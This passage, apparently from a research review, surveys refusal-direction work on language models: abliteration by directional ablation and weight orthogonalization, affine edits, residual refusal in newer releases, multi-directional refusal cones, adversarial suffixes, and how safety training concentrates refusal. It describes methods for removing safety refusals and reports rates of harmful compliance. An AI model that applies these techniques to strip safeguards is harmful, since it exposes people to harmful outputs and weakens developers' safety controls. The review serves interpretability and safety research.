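For example, let the harmless mean be $(5, 0)$ and the harmful mean $(8, 4)$. Their difference is $(3, 4)$, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the components along $\hat{r}$ are 3 for the harmless mean and 8 for the harmful mean. Ablation sets both components to 0, which is below the harmless mean's original 3. Subtracting the difference vector lowers the harmful mean's component to 3, as intended, but also lowers the harmless mean's to −2. The affine edit sets both to 3.

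Marshall and colleagues tested the affine method on ten models, with Llama 3 70B judging whether each reply was a refusal. On Llama 3 8B, they set the component to either the harmless or the harmful mean, regardless of the prompt. At the harmless mean, the model answered both a harmful request and a question about changing careers. At the harmful mean, it refused both, saying it could not give personal advice. Adding a multiple of the difference vector gave less control, because the result depended on how much of the component the prompt had already produced. With the affine method, the model responded most similarly to harmful and harmless prompts when the target was slightly beyond the two means, so the means seem to be only approximately the right reference points.

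Plain ablation failed most clearly on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It carries a running state from token to token instead of looking back over the text with attention. Under directional ablation, it produced strings of digits and word fragments, but it wrote coherent sentences and complied once the harmless mean was restored. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

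This is one model, and the paper gives one example of its output. Recurrence alone probably isn't the cause. Qwen3.8-27B mixes recurrent layers with ordinary attention, and versions of it were among the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison. Young found that at most 0.6% of replies from any of those models were empty, garbled or repetitive. But Young's procedure selected edits that barely changed the first word of harmless replies, so it would have excluded any edit that broke the model. For the transformers in the 2024 paper, the small rise in loss under ablation suggests that setting the component to zero does them fairly little harm. The affine account is convincing as geometry, but the constant matters more in some models than in others.

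Weight orthogonalization and directional ablation both set the component along the refusal direction to zero, so they still match when zero is the wrong target, and both differ from the harmless mean by the same amount. The affine version, which sets the component to that mean instead, can also be made in the weights, at least in a model with bias vectors, because a bias adds the same constant for every input.

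### Compensation by later layers

Refusals could also survive because the rest of the network compensates for what the edit removed, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach such redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also occurs when individual attention heads are switched off, on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

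*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components always push against the signal from an earlier one, in proportion to its strength, so what looks like "repair" is not a reaction to damage. Suppose an early component adds 5 to an answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The later component seems to have made up for a loss of 2, but it followed the same rule throughout. In four models from different families, 68 of the 81 downstream directions examined fitted this straight-line relationship.

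When the equivalence holds, the later layers receive identical streams under both edits and respond identically, so any compensation would weaken both edits equally. These layers can't restore $\hat{r}$ itself, because a fully edited model has no matrix that writes along it, and ablation would delete anything written along it. Compensation would therefore have to produce refusals through other directions. After an incomplete weight edit, however, an unedited layer could write $\hat{r}$ back into the stream.

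It is unknown whether any of this happens with refusal. The experiments on self-repair removed layers, heads or other components, mostly to study how models handle facts, and did not remove a direction from the whole stream. Young mentions self-repair as a possible reason some newer models keep refusing, but does not measure it.

Running full directional ablation on the same models' activations with the same $\hat{r}$ would narrow the explanations. Refusals caused by a post-norm leak or an incomplete weight edit should disappear, because ablation removes the component however it entered the residual stream. Any remaining refusals would have to come from compensation, a badly estimated direction, or parts of refusal that never depended on $\hat{r}$.

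## How much of refusal does one direction carry?

Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their 2024 results fit that description better for some models than for others. They gave the weight-edited models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of attacks on safety training, and used a classifier to count the replies that carried out the request. By that count, the edited Qwen 7B carried out 79.2% of the requests, while the edited Llama 2 7B carried out only 22.6%.

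HarmBench runs each model with its default system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Without the system prompt, the figure rose to 79.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 4.4% to 62.9% for Llama 2 70B. The figure for Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 74.8%. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal.

The weight edit is exact in Llama 2, so the edited model cannot write along $\hat{r}$ with or without the system prompt. The system prompt must therefore reduce harmful replies through some mechanism that doesn't use $\hat{r}$. Refusals may not account for all of the difference, because the classifier counts harmful compliance, and an evasive answer also lowers the score. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the two prompts does not fully explain the gap. They suggest that the model families may differ in how they respond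 to system-level instructions in general.

### Older and newer releases

Developers have changed how they train models since 2024. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), Young compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. The table extends the previous section's figures for the standard edit to all five pairs. It shows the percentage of the same 972 harmful prompts that an automatic judge counted as refused before the edit and after it (the residual refusal).

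| Older and newer release | Older, before | Older, after | Newer, before | Newer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 | 3.6 | 84.1 | 65.0 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7 | 6.9 | 73.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 | 3.9 | 89.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 | 45.2 | 89.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 | 13.8 | 88.5 | 18.0 |

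The two OLMo models refused about equally often before the edit, but the newer one refused much more often after it. The newer Mistral model refused more often than its predecessor before the edit and slightly less often after it. Newer models therefore did not consistently resist the edit better than older ones, which testing only one pair would not have shown.

Most of these differences are within the noise. Young's repeated searches on the small Qwen pair gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single result, so two models have to differ by about 26 points to exceed twice the expected variation. In the four larger pairs, only OLMo's rise of 61.4 points is that large. It was also the only one of 16 comparisons, across four methods, that still stood out when Young assumed results vary less near 0% and 100%. The noise estimate comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and may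 not hold for larger ones.

The judge is another source of error. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two language-model judges agreed well on the edited models' replies, at 0.82, but no human checked their labels. Agreement between the main judge and a count of refusal phrases fell from 0.73 on the unedited models to 0.39 on the edited ones, and the two measures differed by 7 points per model on average. The main judge comes from the same developer as the OLMo models and shares some training data with them, but most of the OLMo result held with the second judge. Averaged over all the direction-based methods, the rise from the older to the newer OLMo was 36.9 points with the main judge and 32.3 with the second.

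The result also depends on the choice of prompts. In the Gemma pair, the same average rose by 49.3 points on requests for malicious code and fell by 6.8 points on all the other harmful requests. For OLMo, it rose on both kinds of request.

The 65.0% residual refusal in Olmo-3.1-32B may overstate how much refusal lies outside $\hat{r}$, because some of $\hat{r}$ may have survived the incomplete edit. On the same model, a higher-rank edit, which an optimiser fits without estimating any refusal direction, left 10.8%, and an edited version that someone else had published left 0.7%. Young therefore treats residual refusal as an upper bound on what would survive a better edit.

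If refusal in these models were spread over several directions, removing more of them should reduce it further. One of Young's methods removes four directions instead of one, but it left less refusal than the single-direction edit in only three of the ten models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, one of the three, it left 41.7% refusal, compared with 65.0% for the single-direction edit. In Qwen2.5-32B, it left 42.7%, compared with 3.9% for the single-direction edit. Young notes that a narrower search may have put the four-direction method at a disadvantage, and warns that the comparison is between kinds of edit and does not test theories about where refusal lies.

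### Necessary without being the whole

A direction can be necessary for a behaviour without carrying everything that produces it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the stream's components along two perpendicular directions, $b_1$ and $b_2$, add up to more than 5. Harmless prompts have components of zero, and a typical harmful prompt has 3 along each direction, for a total of 6. Ablating either direction leaves 3, so the model complies. Each direction is therefore necessary for refusing this prompt but carries only half of the total. If a more flagrant request had 6 along each direction, ablating either one would leave 6, and the model would still refuse.

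The difference in means in this example is $(3, 3)$, midway between the two directions, and ablating it removes the whole total. Ablating any other direction between $b_1$ and $b_2$ also stops the refusal on the typical harmful prompt. For example, ablating $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaves a total of 0.12. Ablating $(0.6, -0.8)$, which lies outside that range, leaves 5.88, and the model still refuses.

Many directions can therefore switch refusal off even when the decision depends on a single number. Researchers who find a second direction that works haven't necessarily found a second mechanism. They also need to know whether the second direction adds anything to the first, and whether it works when the first is left unchanged.

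Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether using more directions improves control of refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Each extra direction up to that number should improve control, both when researchers add the directions to cause refusal and when they ablate them to suppress it. Any further directions should bring almost no improvement. They count a steered reply as a success only if it is also coherent.

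The researchers compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, as in the 2024 paper. They also report that distinct directions worked about equally well, but some may have been nearly the same. One of their three methods, used for a single direction, gives the difference in means. Another, singular value decomposition, gives something close to it if harmful and harmless prompts differ consistently. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference before finding a direction. It worked on Qwen 2.5 3B but not on Llama 3.1 8B, so the Qwen result is the better evidence that a different direction can work.

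Ablating the directions taken from harmful requests did little, however, to stop refusals that follow from an instruction. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling the models to refuse every request and then asking harmless questions. They also estimated directions for this kind of refusal by comparing refusing and agreeing replies to the same harmless questions, but even five of these directions did not give reliable control. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating them was ineffective in every setting tested. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it changed the refusals but also made the replies incoherent.

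A model can therefore refuse because of an instruction without using the direction that controls its trained refusals. This may happen when Llama 2 is given its system prompt. But when Wang and colleagues added an instruction to decline only harmful requests, ablating one direction still suppressed the refusals, so an instruction does not always give a model another way to refuse. They tested two fairly small models, with 50 prompts in each setting.

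### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal involves several mechanisms. They found their directions by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

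They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors with no negative coefficients, and every direction in it should control refusal. With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Allowing negative coefficients would add directions in which one vector counteracts the other, like $(0.6, -0.8)$ in the example above.

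The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As dimensions were added, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly. In the Qwen 2.5 family, performance fell faster in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal. The stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model.

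A single mechanism can also produce a cone, as the example with a single total shows. But in that example, ablating a direction perpendicular to the difference in means has no effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found perpendicular directions that do suppress refusal when ablated, so the example cannot fully explain their results.

The two directions may interact in later layers. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged at that point. But the next block reads the changed stream, and its nonlinear steps may then write a different amount along $r$. The researchers tested this on 128 harmful instructions by measuring the cosine between each direction and the activations at the last token. Ablating the perpendicular direction reduced how strongly the difference-in-means direction appeared in later layers, and vice versa. Some of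 the new direction's effect may therefore pass through the old one.

To rule this out, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. When their search penalized violations of this condition, they still found several directions that suppressed refusal far better than random vectors did, though each new direction worked less well than the ones before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the independent directions together suppressed more refusals with each one added, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

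This is good evidence against the view that refusal depends on $\hat{r}$ alone, because the model often complies even though its activations still point along the difference in means about as much as before. But the search minimises changes in cosine at one token position, which does not rule out an interaction at other positions. The researchers also optimised all the directions to produce the same target replies, which they generated by ablating the difference-in-means direction. They accept that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

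An optimiser might also find directions that make a model comply by a route it never uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether input text can change activations along one of the independent directions. They trained adversarial suffixes to reduce activations along it. The suffixes did so, and the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when the direction was ablated. Because these suffixes were optimised for this purpose, it remains unclear how much the direction contributes when a model refuses an ordinary harmful request.

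### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, which may require a capability they lack or be too incomplete to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal, in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing capabilities or missing information.

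Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had much the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones. The steering was so strong that the model refused nearly everything, which left little room for the directions to differ. But refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect than the others.

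This similarity is less surprising given that a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to some shared direction moves the residual stream half the vector's length along that direction. Steering strongly enough with any of these vectors will therefore produce refusals. The vectors' differences affect the wording of the replies. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, and steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

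Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A small group of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or two. Steering with ten features linked to a given kind of refusal also made the models refuse more, but steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

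Ablation separated the directions more clearly than addition did. On harmful prompts from all 11 categories, ablating a single-category direction turned at most 14.1% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals into answers, while ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of the categories turned 81.1%. In Llama 3 8B, the best single-category direction reached 39.1% and the mixed one 69.5%. An average over one category keeps whatever its prompts have in common, including their topic. Mixing the categories should cancel much of what is specific to each and keep what they all share, so the result fits well with a component common to all the categories.

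It is harder to reconcile with the paper's other ablation result. On a different set of prompts, ablating a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. On the mixed pool, the main safety direction turned only 14.1% of Llama 3 8B's refusals into answers, although Arditi and colleagues had almost eliminated that model's refusals. A direction estimated from 32 prompts of one kind may be a poor estimate. The mixed direction's success is therefore stronger evidence than the other directions' failure, and it shows that one direction can suppress most refusals of many kinds, even though each kind has a different average.

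### Topic, harmfulness and refusal

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic as well. If the harmful ones are about hacking and the harmless ones about cooking, the difference in means includes that difference in topic. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, paired nine categories of harmful prompts with harmless prompts on the same subjects and tested the resulting directions on Qwen 3.5 2B. Removing them barely reduced refusals, even though matching the topics should leave a purer refusal direction. The unedited model refused all ten test prompts, and the edited versions refused at least nine. Directions from unmatched prompts reduced refusals to zero at six different layers.

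Petrov attributes the failure to the matched difference being about a tenth as long as the unmatched one, so that removing it changed the stream too little. But the standard edit divides the vector by its length, so differences of $(3, 4)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ both give $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the same edit. Length could matter directly only if the code skipped this step, and the failure would then be a scaling error and would not be evidence about topic. Length could also matter indirectly, because the same amount of noise turns a short vector further from its true direction. But that doesn't fit well with Petrov's own comparison, in which one set of matched directions captured 60.2% of the difference between refused and answered prompts, against 68.9% for the unmatched set. With one small model and ten test prompts, the finding does not establish that a direction needs topic in it to work,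 but it is a reason to check how much topic contributes to $\hat{r}$.

Even with topic removed, $\hat{r}$ could still mix harmfulness with refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the end of the chat template. They chose these positions because models refuse much less when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal, and some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

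This gives "one direction" a more limited meaning. A model may represent a request's harmfulness in many ways, which vary by category, and combine them into a decision to refuse that lies mostly along $\hat{r}$. Ablating $\hat{r}$ would then prevent the refusal but leave most of those representations intact, as it did in the models whose probe accuracy stayed at 1.0. The model would need $\hat{r}$ to refuse, but $\hat{r}$ needn't encode the reasons for refusing. This account fits most current results for ordinary harmful requests, although the independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that there are other paths to refusal.

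Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used disagreements between models to test whether each signal follows the request or the model's decision. For models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated $\pi_{AB}$, the probability that a score computed from A's activations is higher for a prompt A refused than for one it answered, and $\pi_{BA}$, the same probability for B. Their statistic is

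$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If the score measures only the request, it ranks these prompts the same way in both models. Because B answered every prompt that A refused, a value of 0.7 for A then means 0.3 for B, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each model's score follows its own decisions, $\Pi$ is positive. A direct estimate of the model's probability of opening with a refusal gave 0.45 to 0.49.

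Across 15 models, the signal at the end of the instruction was largely independent of each model's decision whether to refuse, while the signal at the end of the template followed that decision. This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported, on many more models, but gives less support to their description of the instruction signal as a model's internal belief about harm. When Mishra and colleagues reworded the prompts or added persuasive framing, the harmfulness detector that Zhao and colleagues had built from the instruction signal did worse, in every model, than a classifier based only on words and word pairs. More flexible probes at the same position did about as well as classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings. The signal that remains after $\hat{r}$ is removed may therefore partly reflect how a request is worded.

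## Why does safety training gather refusal into one direction?

Refusals are repetitive. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". If the refusals in the training data are just as repetitive, the model learns to begin its reply to nearly every harmful prompt with the same word. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition is one reason refusal ends up in a single direction.

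### Why the first words matter most

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model at each position in harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

Changing the first few tokens is enough to make a model refuse, because a base model can already continue a refusal. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma base model. Safety training therefore only has to teach the opening, and little in it pushes the model to learn more. People who write example refusals don't begin them with a harmful passage. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would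 have written after a harmful opening. After safety training, Llama 2 7B still gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues started the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer.

The mathematics of training supports the same conclusion. If a model already gives the correct next token a high probability, that token contributes little to the gradient, the vector of changes that training makes. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. If the base model gives every later token of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradients from those positions are at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and they stay small if the training steps are small enough.

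Real models only partly satisfy this assumption. In the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models, next-token probability rose sharply after the opening but settled around 0.5, not near 1. The theorem therefore describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general reason: early tokens receive stronger gradients in any next-token training because every later prediction depends on them.

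The model predicts the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last template token. Researchers also compute the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ from activations at the template tokens, so the loss on that first token acts directly on the activations they use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal separating harmful from harmless text is far clearer at the tokens that open the model's turn than in the text the model generates.

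### The gradient of the first-token loss

Let $h$ be the vector at that position that the model turns into scores for the next token. It does so with the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one column $u_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The scores are $o = U^\top h + b$, and the probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

If the training refusal opens with token $r$, the loss on that token is

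$$\ell = -\log p_r = -o_r + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the scores gives $p - e_r$, where $e_r$ is a vector with 1 in the place of token $r$ and 0 everywhere else. The scores depend on $h$ through $U^\top$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h \ell = U(p - e_r) = Up - u_r$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes $h$ along $u_r - Up$. $Up$ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Each example therefore pushes the activation towards the vector for the refusal's first word and away from the vectors for the words the model would otherwise have started with.

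If every refusal opens with "I", $u_r$ is the same for all of them. Only $Up$ varies, and it varies little if the model would otherwise have opened all its answers in similar ways.

An imaginary model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", whose vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on prompt A, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on prompt B. If both refusals open with "I", the pushes are $(0.9, -0.1, -0.8)$ and $(0.9, -0.2, -0.7)$, with a cosine of 0.99. If the refusal to prompt B opens with "Sorry" instead, its push is $(-0.1, 0.8, -0.7)$, and the cosine falls to 0.30. It stays above zero because both examples still push away from "Sure".

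Labunets derives this for supervised fine-tuning only, but the DPO objective gives an even simpler result. DPO compares the log-probability of a refusal with that of a rejected reply. The first words of both, $r$ and $c$, depend on the same $h$ and the same $p$, so the $Up$ terms cancel:

$$(u_r - Up) - (u_c - Up) = u_r - u_c$$

The push is this vector times a positive number that depends on the example. If the refusals all open with "I" and the rejected replies all open with "Sure", every example pushes in exactly the same direction, whatever the model's current probabilities.

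If training works this way, a refusal direction in the last layers should point towards the words that open refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found such a direction in Qwen 3 1.7B. The ten vocabulary tokens that scored highest along it were all forms of "as", and the next was "there", the second most common opening. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the refusals were admissions of ignorance and the direction came from a trained classifier rather than the plain difference in means, which also picked up topic.

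### Counting directions with the stable rank

To describe many examples at once, let the gradients for $N$ prompts be the rows of a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared largest singular value. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the rows' squared lengths, and the squared largest singular value is the largest part of that sum that lies along any one direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel, and 4 if they have equal lengths and are split evenly among four perpendicular directions. Adding a weak new direction raises the ordinary rank by one but barely changes the stable rank.

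Labunets first applies this to the training targets. Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $e_r$ for the $N$ refusals, and let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that open with token $k$. Rows with different openings are perpendicular, so $E^\top E$ is a diagonal matrix with the counts $c_k$ on its diagonal. The squared singular values of $E$ are therefore the counts themselves. They add up to $N$, and the largest is the count of the commonest opening, so

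$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the commonest opening}}$$

The stable rank is 1 with one opening and 4 with four equally common openings. If the four have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the stable rank is $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Adding rare alternatives to a stock phrase therefore raises the stable rank only slightly. At least 96.1% of the replies that Qi and colleagues collected from Llama 2 7B began with "I", which gives a stable rank of at most 1.04.

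The matrix of gradients is $(P - E)U^\top$, where each row of $P$ holds the model's probabilities for one prompt. The stable rank of this matrix can differ from that of $E$ because $P$ adds a part that the examples share, like the push away from "Sure" in the example above. Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 openings, without changing the model. The stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off, because $P$ stayed the same.

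### From the last layer to the middle ones

In OLMo 2 1B, the model in this study, the most effective refusal directions come from layers 7 to 10 of 16, so the argument has to hold in the middle of the network as well as at the end. Going back one layer multiplies the gradients by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. If all the examples shared one invertible Jacobian $J$, the stable rank could rise or fall by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any vector, divided by the smallest.

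This bound is too loose to guarantee that repetitive openings give more concentrated gradients than varied ones in the middle layers. Real transformers also have a different Jacobian for each prompt. With a condition number of 2 at each of eight layers, the bound allows a change by a factor of $4^8$, or 65,536. The measured change was much smaller. In the experiment with 80 prompts, the stable rank of the gradients was between 1.9 and 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so repetitive openings still gave more concentrated gradients in the middle layers.

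There is one more step between gradients and activations, because training moves activations only through the weights. For a small step of size $\eta$, the activation changes by approximately

$$-\eta J_\theta J_\theta^\top \nabla_h \ell$$

where $J_\theta$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights. The direction of movement therefore depends on the network's existing weights as well as on the gradient. To include this, Labunets took one very small training step for each prompt, recorded how far the activation moved, and restored the weights.

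### Evidence from OLMo 2 1B

The developers of OLMo 2 1B released checkpoints from several stages of its training. Labunets computed a difference in means for each, using 60 harmful prompts. The base checkpoint rarely refused, and ablating its vector had almost no effect. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation removed some of those refusals. In the three later checkpoints, from DPO onwards, ablation removed many more. The direction changed little after supervised fine-tuning, so later training seems to have made refusal depend on it more. The checkpoints differ in training data and length as well as method, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

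Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They ablated each version's own refusal direction and counted refusals of 100 harmful requests. The rate fell from 21% to 17% in the base model, from 99% to 79% in a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and from 98% to 1% in Meta's Instruct model. When they ablated the fine-tuned version's direction in the Instruct model, refusals fell to 36%. That direction reduced refusals more in the Instruct model than in the version it came from, so a poor estimate of the direction is unlikely to be the main reason the fine-tuned version kept refusing.

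Labunets's derivation predicts that supervised fine-tuning will concentrate refusal into one direction, but in both model families, refusal depended heavily on a single direction only in models that had further training. The DPO gradient could help explain this, because it always lies along $u_r - u_c$, but neither paper tested this explanation.

Labunets also used seven sets of prompts to check whether training steps move activations as the theory predicts. On average, a step towards a refusal's first word moved the activations along the refusal direction. Steps towards the first word of a compliant reply, or towards a random English word, moved them the other way. At layer 7, the main axis of the movements had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This match is partial but substantial, since random vectors in this model typically have an absolute cosine of about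 0.02.

The stable ranks matched more closely. Labunets subtracted the mean harmless activation from each harmful activation and compared the resulting matrix with the matrix of movements. With 60 prompts in each set, both matrices had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. But every row of the first matrix includes the difference between the harmful and harmless means, so its stable rank will be low whenever those means are far apart compared with the scatter around them.

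With the averages removed, the remaining directions in the two matrices overlapped only partly. At layer 15, the overlap was larger for refusals than for other replies. At layer 7, where ablation works, the overlap depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the reply was a refusal.

The starting point is also a problem, because Labunets took these steps from the finished Instruct model, which already uses this direction to refuse. In such a model, almost any change that makes a refusal's first word more likely would probably move activations along the direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the direction and the first word are linked, but weaker evidence about how the direction formed.

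### Varying the openings

If repetitive openings concentrate refusal, more varied ones should spread it out and make ablation less effective. Labunets first tested this without training, by choosing nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that the model refused. Depending on the set, the refusals written for these prompts in the source dataset began with 1 to 16 different tokens. Sets with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation removed slightly fewer of their refusals. But the sets contained different prompts, so they may have differed in other ways, and the model's own refusals were much less varied than the written ones.

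Labunets avoided the first problem in a controlled experiment that used the same prompts throughout. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, distributed as evenly as possible. By the lemma, the targets' stable rank was then at most 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two limits are below 12 and 16 because 40 doesn't divide evenly by either number. Labunets trained a separate copy of the model on each version and stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. This kept the copies' initial refusal rates similar, since a copy that refused less to begin with would also have had fewer refusals to lose.

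With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher, mostly in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the models through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and at most 0.375 with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

Because Labunets changed the openings and kept the questions the same, this experiment is the best evidence that the wording of refusals affects how well ablation works. But the copies started from a model that already had a refusal direction, so the experiment only shows how new refusals are added to an existing mechanism. The number of training steps also differed between versions. In the two models Labunets followed, ablation became less effective as training continued, even though the openings stayed the same, so something besides the variety of openings also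 matters.

The results come from one small model and may not carry over to larger ones. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, Winninger could not suppress refusal by ablating one direction, whichever way he estimated it. Labunets also tested each direction on the same prompts used to estimate it, and removed only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, removing all three might work as well as removing one did before. Labunets says that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

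### Training that delays the refusal

If the first word matters so much, refusal should look different in models that learn to write something else before they refuse, as models trained on extended refusals do. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B) in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a form of preference training called ORPO, and supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about a request before deciding whether to refuse it.

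In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference in means relative to the size of the activations peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

This fits the first-word account, since a reply that begins with reasoning doesn't begin with a stock refusal. But the difference was spread over more layers, and it may not have been spread over more directions within any one layer. The ORPO models were also trained on fewer prompts than the others, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method.

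Other work shows that safety training need not act mainly on the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its reply. The model's divergence from the untrained model was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training with DPO in stages suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. Shallow alignment therefore seems to result from how developers usually train models. Neither measurement shows how many directions refusal uses.

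### Base models that already refuse

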